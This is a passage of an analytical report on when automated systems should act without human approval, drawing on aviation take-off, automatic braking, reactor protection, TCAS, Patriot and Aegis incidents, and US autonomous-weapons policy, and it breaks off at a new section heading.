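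The pilot may have only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can look much like an engine failure. The pilot must have begun to stop by the time the aircraft reaches V1, so a pilot who is still deciding at that speed can no longer stop safely.

Overruns after an abandoned take-off are rare. Inagaki's chapter in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999) reports that pilots abandon one take-off in 3,000 and that one in 1,000 of those ends in an overrun, or about one overrun in three million take-offs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot had abandoned the take-off above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of the accidents by continuing the take-off or by stopping correctly.

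The model rests on five assumptions:

- The alarm is sometimes false.
- The pilot needs time to recognise the alarm, decide and act.
- The pilot may take a true alarm for a false one, or the reverse.
- The pilot may be unable to tell which it is. A trustful pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful pilot assumes that it is working.
- Wrong or late decisions have costs, which depend on the situation.

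Inagaki compared the expected loss, meaning the costs weighted by their probabilities, when a computer decides and when either kind of pilot does.

| When the alarm sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot: the computer does no better than a trustful pilot and worse than a distrustful one |
| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the situation |
| So near V1 that only a computer could begin to stop in time | Depends on the situation |
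| So near V1 that not even a computer could | The computer, which always continues the take-off |

Far below V1, the pilot has time to spot a false alarm, which is presumably why the computer does no better there. In the last moments before V1, spotting a false alarm no longer matters, because the aircraft should take off whether or not the engine has failed. The only serious mistake left is trying to stop, which a pilot may still do when the engine has failed before V1, because the rule seems to require it.

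Inagaki concludes that authority over the decision should pass between the pilot and the computer as the situation changes, which engineers call trading of authority. Close to V1, the case for letting the computer decide also depends on the pilot being likely to hesitate over whether the alarm is true. At speeds where the right choice between pilot and computer depends on the situation, an airline would need real figures for false alarms, reaction times and the consequences of each mistake.

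### How far a better display can go

The wording of the alarm is part of the pilot's difficulty. "Engine failure" means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to work out which applies while the speed is changing. In the model, a display that shows "Go" makes the pilot as good as the computer in the last moments before V1. This result leaves open who should decide when only a computer could begin to stop in time.

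Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested such a display. A "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. However, "Abort" becomes wrong when the aircraft passes V1, which can happen almost immediately after the message appears. They argued that such short-lived advice may affect people's trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves.

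The same three researchers also ran experiments comparing better displays with trading of authority, in which authority can pass between person and computer. Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with the displays alone. He gives no figures, so the gap may have been small. Other displays might do better. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* describes a prototype that helps pilots judge how fast the aircraft is gaining or losing speed, and reports promising results from a full-flight simulator.

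### Warning a driver or braking

On the road, the choice is often between warning a person and acting for them. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who does nothing when the car ahead brakes hard. The driver's own car has a computer that can sound a warning or apply the brakes. Its chance of preventing a crash follows in three steps:

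1. The computer has to detect the hazard. Call the chance of this P(hazard detected).
2. It has to notice that the driver isn't braking. Call this P(inaction detected). If the two detections fail independently, the chance that both succeed is P(hazard detected) × P(inaction detected).
3. If the computer then brakes, and the brakes work, it prevents the crash. If it only warns, the driver also has to respond in time, so the chance is P(hazard detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(response in time).

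Suppose the computer detects 98% of hazards and 99% of failures to brake. Braking automatically then prevents 0.98 × 0.99, or 97%, of the crashes. Warning the driver prevents 92% if 95% of drivers respond in time, but only 39% if 40% do. In this comparison, warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking, because it also depends on the driver responding in time.

The computer is equally likely to be wrong whether it warns or brakes. A false warning annoys the driver, but braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to hit this one. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting as long as possible before judging the situation, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this would leave the driver less time to respond to a warning. Waiting therefore strengthens the case for letting the computer brake, because it makes alarms more reliable and warnings less useful.

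### The price of a false alarm

A simple calculation can weigh the crashes that warnings fail to prevent against the harm from false actions. It needs four quantities, whose letters have nothing to do with their earlier uses:

- *q*, the chance that an alarm is true;
- *r*, the chance that a warned person acts in time;
- *L*, the loss from an accident;
- *C*, the extra cost of a false action over a false warning.

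If the computer only warns, an accident follows when the alarm is true and the person fails to act, so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *r*)*L*. If the computer acts, it prevents that accident but adds a cost of *C* whenever the alarm is false, so the expected extra cost is (1 − *q*)*C*. Acting is better when

*q*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose an accident costs 100 units and a false action costs 10 units more than a false warning.

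| Share of alarms that are true | Acting is better if fewer than this share of warned people respond in time |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never better |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

When only 5% of alarms are true, acting loses more than warning, even if nobody responds to the warnings. Ignored warnings would lose an average of 5 units per alarm, and false actions would lose 9.5. With these losses, acting can be worthwhile only if more than one alarm in eleven is true. A short deadline lowers *r* but does not make the alarm more reliable, so it does not by itself justify autonomy.

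Alarms for rare dangers can easily fall below that level. Suppose the computer makes a million judgements about drivers who aren't braking, 1,000 of which involve a real hazard. If it detects 98% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe cases, it produces 980 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only 9% of its alarms are true, just short of one in eleven. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% makes about 50% of the alarms true, and acting is then better if fewer than about 90% of drivers respond in time.

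A surge can also make false actions more harmful. A triage aid might move patients to the front of the queue when it detects signs of collapse. On a quiet night, a false alarm might delay a man with a sore shoulder, but after a bombing it might delay someone who is bleeding heavily. If *C* rises from 10 to 40 and half the alarms are true, acting is better than warning only if fewer than 60% of warned nurses respond in time, down from 90%. Nurses will respond to fewer warnings in a surge, but hospitals should not assume that this outweighs the greater harm from mistakes.

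The balance of costs also explains why pilots should not treat all doubtful alarms alike. Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, discusses what pilots should assume when they can't tell in time whether an alarm is true:

- They should believe a terrain alarm, because a needless climb costs the airline some money and ignoring a true alarm may destroy the aircraft.
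- They should disbelieve an engine alarm during the take-off run, because hesitation may already have carried them too close to V1 to stop.
- For a collision alarm, he considers the question unsettled, because a needless manoeuvre in crowded airspace can create conflicts with other aircraft.

False warnings also do harm, because people learn to ignore them. Early terrain alarms were wrong so often that pilots began to dismiss them, and some airlines decided not to install the system. Inagaki reports that only a few per cent of airlines flew without it, but that they had about 30% of the accidents in which crews unknowingly flew a working aircraft into the ground or water. Those airlines may have been less safe in other ways, so the missing alarms may not explain the whole difference.

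An experiment in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume shows how letting a machine act can both help and harm. Thirty computer science students ran a simulated heating plant and dealt with leaking or broken pipes. In one mode, the computer gave warnings and suggestions. In the other, it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant without an order. Its warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

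There were far more accidents, such as floods and overheated water, when the computer could not act by itself. But there were fewer unnecessary shutdowns when people stayed in control, and less reliable warnings led to more of them. For small faults, people limited the loss of water better than the computer did, especially with reliable warnings. For severe faults, the computer did better whether or not the warnings were reliable. This fits the rule, because when a pipe bursts, delay does more harm than a needless shutdown.

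### Final authority and responsibility

Many engineers and pilots object to ever letting a machine act without a person's agreement. Human-centred automation, a school of design that developed largely in aviation, holds that the person must always have final authority over the machine. One reason is that the person is responsible for the outcome, and it seems unfair to blame someone for what a machine did against their wishes or before they could object.

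Under American law, the pilot in command is responsible for a flight however much automation is in use, even if the pilot is on the ground. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett said that a person can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". She warned that people are expected to supervise increasingly complex systems, notice subtle problems in time and take over instantly.

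Inagaki and Sheridan reply that responsibility requires the ability to act, which a formal right to decide does not provide. It may be wrong to blame drivers merely because they had full authority if they had too little time to understand the danger and brake. Inagaki and Sheridan also point to a 1968 international road traffic convention that requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A strict reading would rule out automatic braking, even when the driver has failed to brake and the computer could prevent the crash.

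Inagaki compares the computer to capable staff in a crisis who know what to do but wait for their manager to approve each step. The manager is capable too, but can't deal with all the requests in time and wants to shout at them to get on with it. Inagaki also cites Rouse's argument that people who most need an aid often have the least attention to spare for instructing it. Someone with enough time to supervise the aid properly could probably have done the task with little help.

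The analogy is weak because a manager can hold staff, but not software, to account afterwards. Inagaki and Sheridan's reply shows why blaming the driver may be unfair, but not who should answer for a needless emergency stop that injures someone in the car behind. One reasonable candidate is whoever decided beforehand when the machine could act. That person or company had months to study the false alarms and choose a threshold, whereas the driver had a second. The same reasoning would make a hospital answerable for the rules on when a triage aid could reorder the queue.

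A better reason than blame for always giving people the last word is that designers can't foresee every situation, and a person may have information the machine lacks. For example, a driver may see a police officer waving traffic into the next lane. This is a strong reason to let people override a machine when they have time, but a much weaker one when the machine has to act before anyone could understand what was happening.

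### Helping drivers and blocking them

People seem to object less to a machine that does what they have failed to do than to one that stops them from doing what they want. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which the driver either failed to brake or was about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer either warned the driver or intervened.

Drivers accepted automatic braking well. They did not fully accept a system that ignored their steering, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did when drivers disregarded the warnings. The computer made no errors about the traffic or the driver in these experiments, so errors can't explain the reluctance. Drivers might be even more reluctant to accept a real system that sometimes blocked a safe lane change.

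A compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer but still let the driver change lanes by turning it harder. Inagaki and Sheridan call this soft protection. If the computer detects both the lane change and the danger, a complete block prevents the accident, but soft protection prevents it only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. The advantage of soft protection is that a driver with a good reason to change lanes can do so even when the computer is wrong.

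The distinction could matter in other fields. Hospital staff might accept an aid that orders an urgent blood test nobody remembered, yet resent one that refuses to release a drug a doctor has ordered. The take-off model may face similar resistance, because giving the computer authority in the last moments before V1 would mean preventing a pilot from stopping.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people's trust in a machine that acted without letting them intervene held up if it was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable and still made some errors. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the machine and it was right. A short explanation afterward might help restore trust, because people who understood why the machine had acted would have less reason to count a correct action as a mistake.

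### Error rates, independence and the time left

Using the expected-loss rule requires knowing *q* and *r*, and both can change. A hospital could estimate them by running an aid in warning mode for some months and recording how many alarms were true and how quickly staff responded. But a bombing could raise the share of true alarms, because more patients would be seriously ill, or lower it, because unfamiliar injuries might cause more false alarms.

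These changes can cancel out. In the driving example with a 1% false-alarm rate, making real hazards ten times as common would raise the share of true alarms from 9% to about 50%. If the false-alarm rate also rose tenfold, to 10%, the share would fall back to 9%. The hospital would therefore need to measure both changes to know whether an emergency had strengthened the case for acting.

Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer's two detections fail independently. With the rates used above, this hardly matters, because the chance that both detections succeed must lie between 97% and 98% however the failures are related. It would matter more if each detection succeeded only 70% of the time, because the chance that both succeed could then be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

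A more serious connection is between the machine's failures and the person's. The formula for warnings uses a fixed probability for the driver's response and leaves out the chance that a driver will notice a danger without a warning. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, tested how warnings affect drivers' responses. Twenty students used a driving simulator in which the car controlled its own speed but could not brake hard enough in an emergency. When the car ahead slowed sharply, they took 1.62 seconds on average to brake without a warning system and 1.29 seconds after several correct warnings.

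When the warning then failed to sound, the students took 2.63 seconds to respond, a full second longer than before they had a warning system. Students whose warning failed again on the next trial responded much faster, so the first failure had made them alert again. But ratings of trust soon recovered, and Inagaki and colleagues concluded that one failure would not keep drivers vigilant for long. A warning system can therefore make people worse at catching what it misses, and a calculation that counts only successful warnings will overstate its benefit.

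The third assumption is that someone knows how much time is left. In the same paper, Inagaki and colleagues simulated two cars travelling at 100 kilometres an hour when the one in front braked hard. They compared a warning alone, a warning followed by automatic braking if the driver did nothing for two seconds, and a warning with immediate automatic braking. Simulated drivers became less attentive after a run of uneventful slowdowns and more attentive after an alarming one. The table shows the number of crashes in 5,000 runs when one slowdown in ten was alarming and attention fell after ten uneventful ones in a row.

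| What the computer did | Crashes with an 80-metre gap | Crashes with a 50-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| Warned only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Warned, then braked after two seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Warned and braked at once | 0 | 0 |

The two-second delay gives the driver a chance to respond first, as in management by exception. The delay did no harm when the cars were 80 metres apart, but at 50 metres it removed most of the benefit of automatic braking. Shortening it to one second might leave the driver too little time to respond. The right level of autonomy depended on the distance between the cars, which a car can measure.

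The simulation included no false alarms, so immediate braking had no chance to cause harm. It also shows how delayed braking, used as a backup to a warning, might make matters worse. With the warning alone, there were only 19 crashes at 50 metres when drivers became less attentive after twenty uneventful slowdowns instead of ten. If drivers relaxed after ten because they expected the car to brake for them, there would be 1,280 crashes with delayed braking. That change in attention is hypothetical, but immediate braking would have avoided the crashes in both cases.

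Many decisions have no clear equivalent of V1 or the distance to the next car. A patient with internal bleeding may have ten minutes or three hours, and the triage aid can't measure which. A hospital could set a limit by letting the aid move a flagged patient forward if no nurse responded within five minutes. Like the two-second delay, this would work only if the limit was short compared with the time the patient had.

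## Machines that act because people cannot act in time

Engineers have already let machines act first in a few emergencies that leave people only seconds or minutes to respond. The table lists five such systems. Four act on their own, while the collision avoidance system in airliners, TCAS, tells the pilots what to do.

| System | Trigger | Time available | Permitted action | What people can do |
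|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor protection | A measurement such as coolant pressure passes a set limit | Seconds to about 30 minutes | Shut down the reactor, start emergency cooling | Shut down sooner, take over later |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters | The predicted path is about to leave no room to pull up | A second or two | Roll upright and climb | Cancel the manoeuvre or switch the system off |
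| TCAS in airliners | The time until two aircraft meet falls below a limit | About 15 to 35 seconds | Tell the pilots to climb or descend | Disregard the instruction |
| Automatic emergency braking in cars | Distance and closing speed imply a crash | A second or two | Brake | Steer or accelerate |
| Ship and missile defence | An object's speed, height and course match a threat | Seconds to a few minutes | Fire at the object | Depends on the mode |

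### Half an hour without operators

Reactor designers first estimate how long a confused crew might need to respond to an alarm. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first issued in 1984, gives minimum times for this estimate. Designers allow time for operators to diagnose the problem after the alarm, then more time for each control they must use. If the plant would pass a safety limit before that total time is up, designers can't count on the operators and have to automate the response.

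Suppose a leak would uncover the nuclear fuel in 20 minutes. If designers allow the crew 20 minutes to diagnose the leak and one minute to operate each of three switches, the total is 23 minutes, so the cooling pumps must start automatically. This is necessary even if most crews would start them within five minutes, because the design has to work for a crew that misreads its instruments.

Many countries use a simpler figure of about 30 minutes. British regulators expect automatic protection against any fault that develops faster than that, and German rules have long required plants to manage without operators for the first half hour. American regulators treat 30 minutes as a benchmark and may accept less if a plant's owner can show that crews reliably act sooner.

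These rules limit what designers may assume, but they don't stop operators from acting earlier. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the automatic shutdown failed because two circuit breakers stuck, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators overrode an automatic safety response that was correct. The reactor shut down within seconds, and the emergency pumps started after two minutes. A valve had stuck open and was draining the coolant, but because of one instrument's reading, the operators thought the system held too much water and cut the flow from the pumps within a few minutes. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running.

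Shutting down a reactor needlessly is usually a safer mistake than failing to shut it down, since it costs the owner only some electricity sales. But a shutdown does not end the danger, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, and three of them melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

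Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. A warning is little help to a pilot who is unconscious. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic system to prevent these crashes in 2014, after about three decades of research and flight tests.

The system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

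Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that stepped in early would keep interrupting them, and they would switch it off. The designers therefore wanted the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. To keep needless activations rare, it waits until almost the last moment when recovery is still possible. By then a competent pilot who meant to pull up would have done so. As with automatic braking, waiting that long leaves no time for the pilot to respond to a warning.

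By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots. In 2016 a student passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the Arizona desert while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when he might have noticed the danger a second later. The Air Force has publicised saves far more than needless activations, so outsiders can't easily work out what share of activations was necessary.

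### The collision at Überlingen

TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If two aircraft both carry it, their units coordinate opposite instructions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". This works only if both crews obey, or if one obeys and the other does nothing.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two screens alone. Technicians had taken down his main telephone lines and part of his own collision alarm for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. The report by Germany's accident investigators (2004) gives the sequence:

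| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller told the Tupolev again to descend |

The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction to descend. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

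Either the controller's instructions or TCAS would probably have prevented the collision alone. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, it would have passed above. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions to either crew, because the system sent them only to the cockpits.

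The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller instead of TCAS, but the rules in force had not settled which to obey. The investigators found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's own manual treated the controller as the main protection against collisions. In January 2001, the same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners carrying a total of 677 people, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb.

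In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. A later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. Airbus developed an autopilot that can itself fly the manoeuvre TCAS instructs, which regulators first approved for the A380 in 2009.

TCAS still depends on the other aircraft's transponder. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people. The jet's transponder was not transmitting, so neither crew got an instruction from TCAS.

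### Brakes and warnings

Cars provide the largest body of evidence, because millions of similar ones are on the road with and without automatic braking. Cicchino (2017), of America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police records of rear-end crashes. Cars with only a collision warning had 27% fewer such crashes than cars with neither system, and cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer. This difference is consistent with many drivers responding to a warning too late.

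In 2025, a partnership of American carmakers and regulators reported that automatic braking was associated with 46% fewer rear-end crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% fewer in those from 2021 to 2023. It was associated with only 9% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The car brakes in both cases, but a pedestrian is harder to detect than the back of a car and may step out with less than a second's notice.

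False braking still happens. In 2022 regulators opened an investigation covering 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. Few drivers report these incidents, so the true number was surely higher, but it would have to be far higher to outweigh a halving of rear-end crashes.

### Ships, missiles and friendly aircraft

An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves may come into view less than a minute before it hits. American cruisers and destroyers defend themselves with Aegis, the system aboard the USS Vincennes, whose crew misread an airliner as an attacker. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) describes four modes:

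- In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to decide when to shoot and at what.
- In automatic special mode, people set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out.
- In automatic mode, people see the data but the system works without them.
- In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that officers make much of the decision to fire in advance. They write rules specifying which objects the system may engage, based on features such as speed, height and direction, and choose the rules to suit the waters they are in. A crew can also stop all firing.

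Automatic defences have a mixed record. American warships have shot down many missiles and drones over the Red Sea since 2023. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its last line of defence, an automatic gun called Phalanx, against a missile about a mile away. But in 1991 the Phalanx on another American ship fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips and hit the battleship USS Missouri, and in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Keeping people in charge did not prevent such errors. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Navy fighter on its captain's orders, though both crew members survived.

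Patriot, the US Army's missile defence system, killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew, thinking it was coming for them, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they had to cover many different missiles. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes and communications it needed to check the aircraft's identity. The battery's crew had trained for typical threats but had little training in recognising false alarms.

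Ten days later another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By Scharre's account, crews had put their launchers on standby after the first accident so that nothing could fire without a further step. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

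The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missile attacks, but coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile. If Patriot had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for an attack, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Even that low an error rate would have been far too high because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles. Alarms about rare road hazards are mostly false for the same reason. The board also found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust it. It recommended giving the operators more control.

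### The American exemption for fast attacks

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, governs how the American military develops and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

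Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised ones for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It defines neither kind of attack, but in this report's terms a time-critical attack creates deadline pressure and a saturation attack is a surge.

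A weapon qualifies for this exemption only if all of the following hold:

- An operator supervises it and can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- It selects and engages only materiel, meaning equipment.
- It is for local defence.
- It protects either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

A separate exemption from senior approval covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review, and officials should document why each one qualifies. Commanders must get senior approval before they let a weapon exempted for base defence select targets in an attack.

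Limiting the exemption to materiel protects people less than it may appear to, because an aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot in it. As written, the exemption would cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, and both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 would count as materiel. The exemption depends on a weapon's purpose and who supervises it, but Patriot's problem was that it could not reliably identify aircraft. Supervision is also weakest in these cases, because the operator may have no time to check a track before the weapon fires.

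Still, the exemption has a reasonable basis. Incoming missiles will kill the people on a ship if nobody fires, so waiting for certainty isn't safe. The defended area is also small enough that officers can often keep friendly aircraft out of it. A further review by senior officials would not give the crew more time, but it might have exposed Patriot's broad classification rules before anyone depended on them.

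The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must now notify Congress of any waiver, and of any change to the directive within 30 days.

### The 2026 revision

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and requires annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention the exemption for fast attacks.

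There is no clear public sign that the department has issued the update. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* was still discussing what the update should contain in the week of the deadline. The 2023 wording is therefore the best available guide to the exemption, but anyone relying on it should check for a newer text. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued guidance in November meant to shorten the approval of weapons that destroy drones. Drone swarms are an obvious example of a saturation attack, so many of these weapons might be exempt from the senior review anyway.

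Officials have not always described the current rule accurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. An Aegis officer who writes the firing rules in advance may therefore satisfy the directive without approving any of the shots.

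Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Part of the difficulty is that the Pentagon's directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous by how people intend to use it, so the same hardware could count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous.

Congress may write some of this into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would keep the existing review process and require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and return it to manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how each system selected its targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's operational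 testing office, which would get more work under the bill, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill's passage through the full Congress is uncertain, and the House version is sparser.

A record of near misses could be the most useful part. Patriot's two fatal errors showed that something was wrong, but they were too few to establish how often the problem occurred. Investigators of the take-off, braking and collision alarms described earlier had far more cases to learn from.

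### What Patriot lacked

Reactor protection, ground collision avoidance, TCAS and automatic braking each take one narrow kind of action in response to something instruments can measure, such as pressure, height or closing speed. With all four, a mistaken action usually does less harm than a mistaken failure to act. Engineers tested each system for years and kept learning from its ordinary use.

Patriot had the first of these. It could only launch an interceptor, but a narrow action can still be a deadly one.

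Patriot's trigger was weaker than a reactor's. High pressure in a reactor is the danger itself, or very close to it. Patriot measured speed, height and course well enough, but then had to infer from them what the object was and whose side it was on. A steep, fast descent fits both a missile and a Tornado coming in to land. Identification equipment should have distinguished them, but it failed. The false missile track before the second accident was worse, because the object Patriot was tracking did not exist.

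Firing at a friendly aircraft kills its crew, while holding fire against a real missile may kill everyone at the base. Because either mistake can kill, a designer can't make up for a poor trigger by favouring one action, as reactor designers do. The 2003 batteries favoured firing, even though friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles thousands to one.

Patriot was tested for a long time, but much of that testing was for a different kind of war. Its makers designed it during the Cold War to face large attacks, and its crews had little practice in a sky full of friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, wrote that tests had revealed the classification problem long before 2003 and that the Army had not properly fixed it.

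### A general adviser

An AI that advises doctors, security analysts or commanders on any problem they bring to it starts without the first feature, because it may recommend almost anything. It may have some of the other features for part of its work.

| Field | Measurable trigger | Safer default | Long testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | For vital signs, less so for a diagnosis | Sometimes, but helping one patient can delay another | On ordinary patients, rarely on disasters |
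| Computer security | Partly, though attackers try to look normal | Often, if the action is easy to undo | Against past attacks |
| Military command | Seldom, because intent is invisible | Holding fire, except under attack | Hardly ever in a real war |

Doctors already use one such machine, the implanted defibrillator. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, long before an ambulance could arrive. It sometimes shocks a patient who didn't need it, which is painful and frightening, but missing a cardiac arrest is usually fatal. Its success at this task doesn't justify letting it choose the patient's drugs. Likewise, it might be reasonable to let a triage aid call a nurse when a patient's oxygen level collapses, but that wouldn't justify letting it decide who goes to surgery.

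In computer security, an AI could cut a suspicious laptop off from the network before stolen data leaves it. If the AI is wrong, the laptop's owner loses an hour. The same action against the server that runs an intensive care unit could kill someone, so permission to disconnect a machine should depend on what the machine does as well as on the alarm. Attackers, unlike a reactor leak, can also adapt to the system that detects them. They may learn what makes the AI disconnect computers and then provoke it into disconnecting important ones, so good results against past attacks are weak evidence that it would resist this manipulation.

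AI that advises commanders has the weakest case for autonomy. An officer planning an attack can nearly always stop, as reactors and cars can by default, because most targets will still be there after another check. In missile defence, time is short because a missile is already incoming, but in the strikes on Iran, much of the hurry came from the commanders' own demand for targets. The case for automatic defence therefore doesn't justify skipping checks in an attack.

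Directive 3000.09 may not cover such an adviser. It excludes cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that finds and ranks targets for people to strike could avoid the senior review even if those people approve whatever it suggests. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would formally make the software subject to review, but reviewers would then have to test a system with many triggers and many possible actions, and none of the five machines provides a model for such testing.

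## Switching autonomy up and down as workload changes

A reactor's protection system works the same way on busy and quiet shifts, but a hospital might want its triage aid's autonomy to change with workload. Nurses could approve every recommendation on ordinary nights, and the aid could place some patients by itself in a surge. The designer of such a system, known as adaptive automation, has to choose what triggers a change and who makes it.

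### Three triggers

Inagaki sorts the triggers into three kinds.

| Trigger | Input | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined event | A fact about the situation, such as a declared major incident | A change planned in advance | The event overloads nobody, or overload comes without the event |
| A measurement of the person | Heart rate, pupil size, response times or errors | A change when the reading passes a limit | The reading is noisy, late or ambiguous |
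| A model of the person | The tasks under way or expected soon | A change when predicted workload passes a limit | The model doesn't fit this person or this emergency |

An event is the easiest trigger to build. It can make the computer act at once, prepare an action for a person to approve, or take over minor tasks so the person can concentrate on the main one. In the last case, the computer also decides which tasks are minor.

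Measurements let a system adapt to the individual, but they often reveal trouble only after it has begun. They can also be misleading. When the software company described earlier doubled its output, its reviewers approved more changes without comment. A system that treated quick approvals as a sign of spare capacity would send such reviewers even more work.

Models can predict future workload. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, for example, describes one that can estimate whether taking a task away from a struggling person would help. But two nurses with the same tasks may get the same predicted workload even if one has been awake all night.

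### Who should switch

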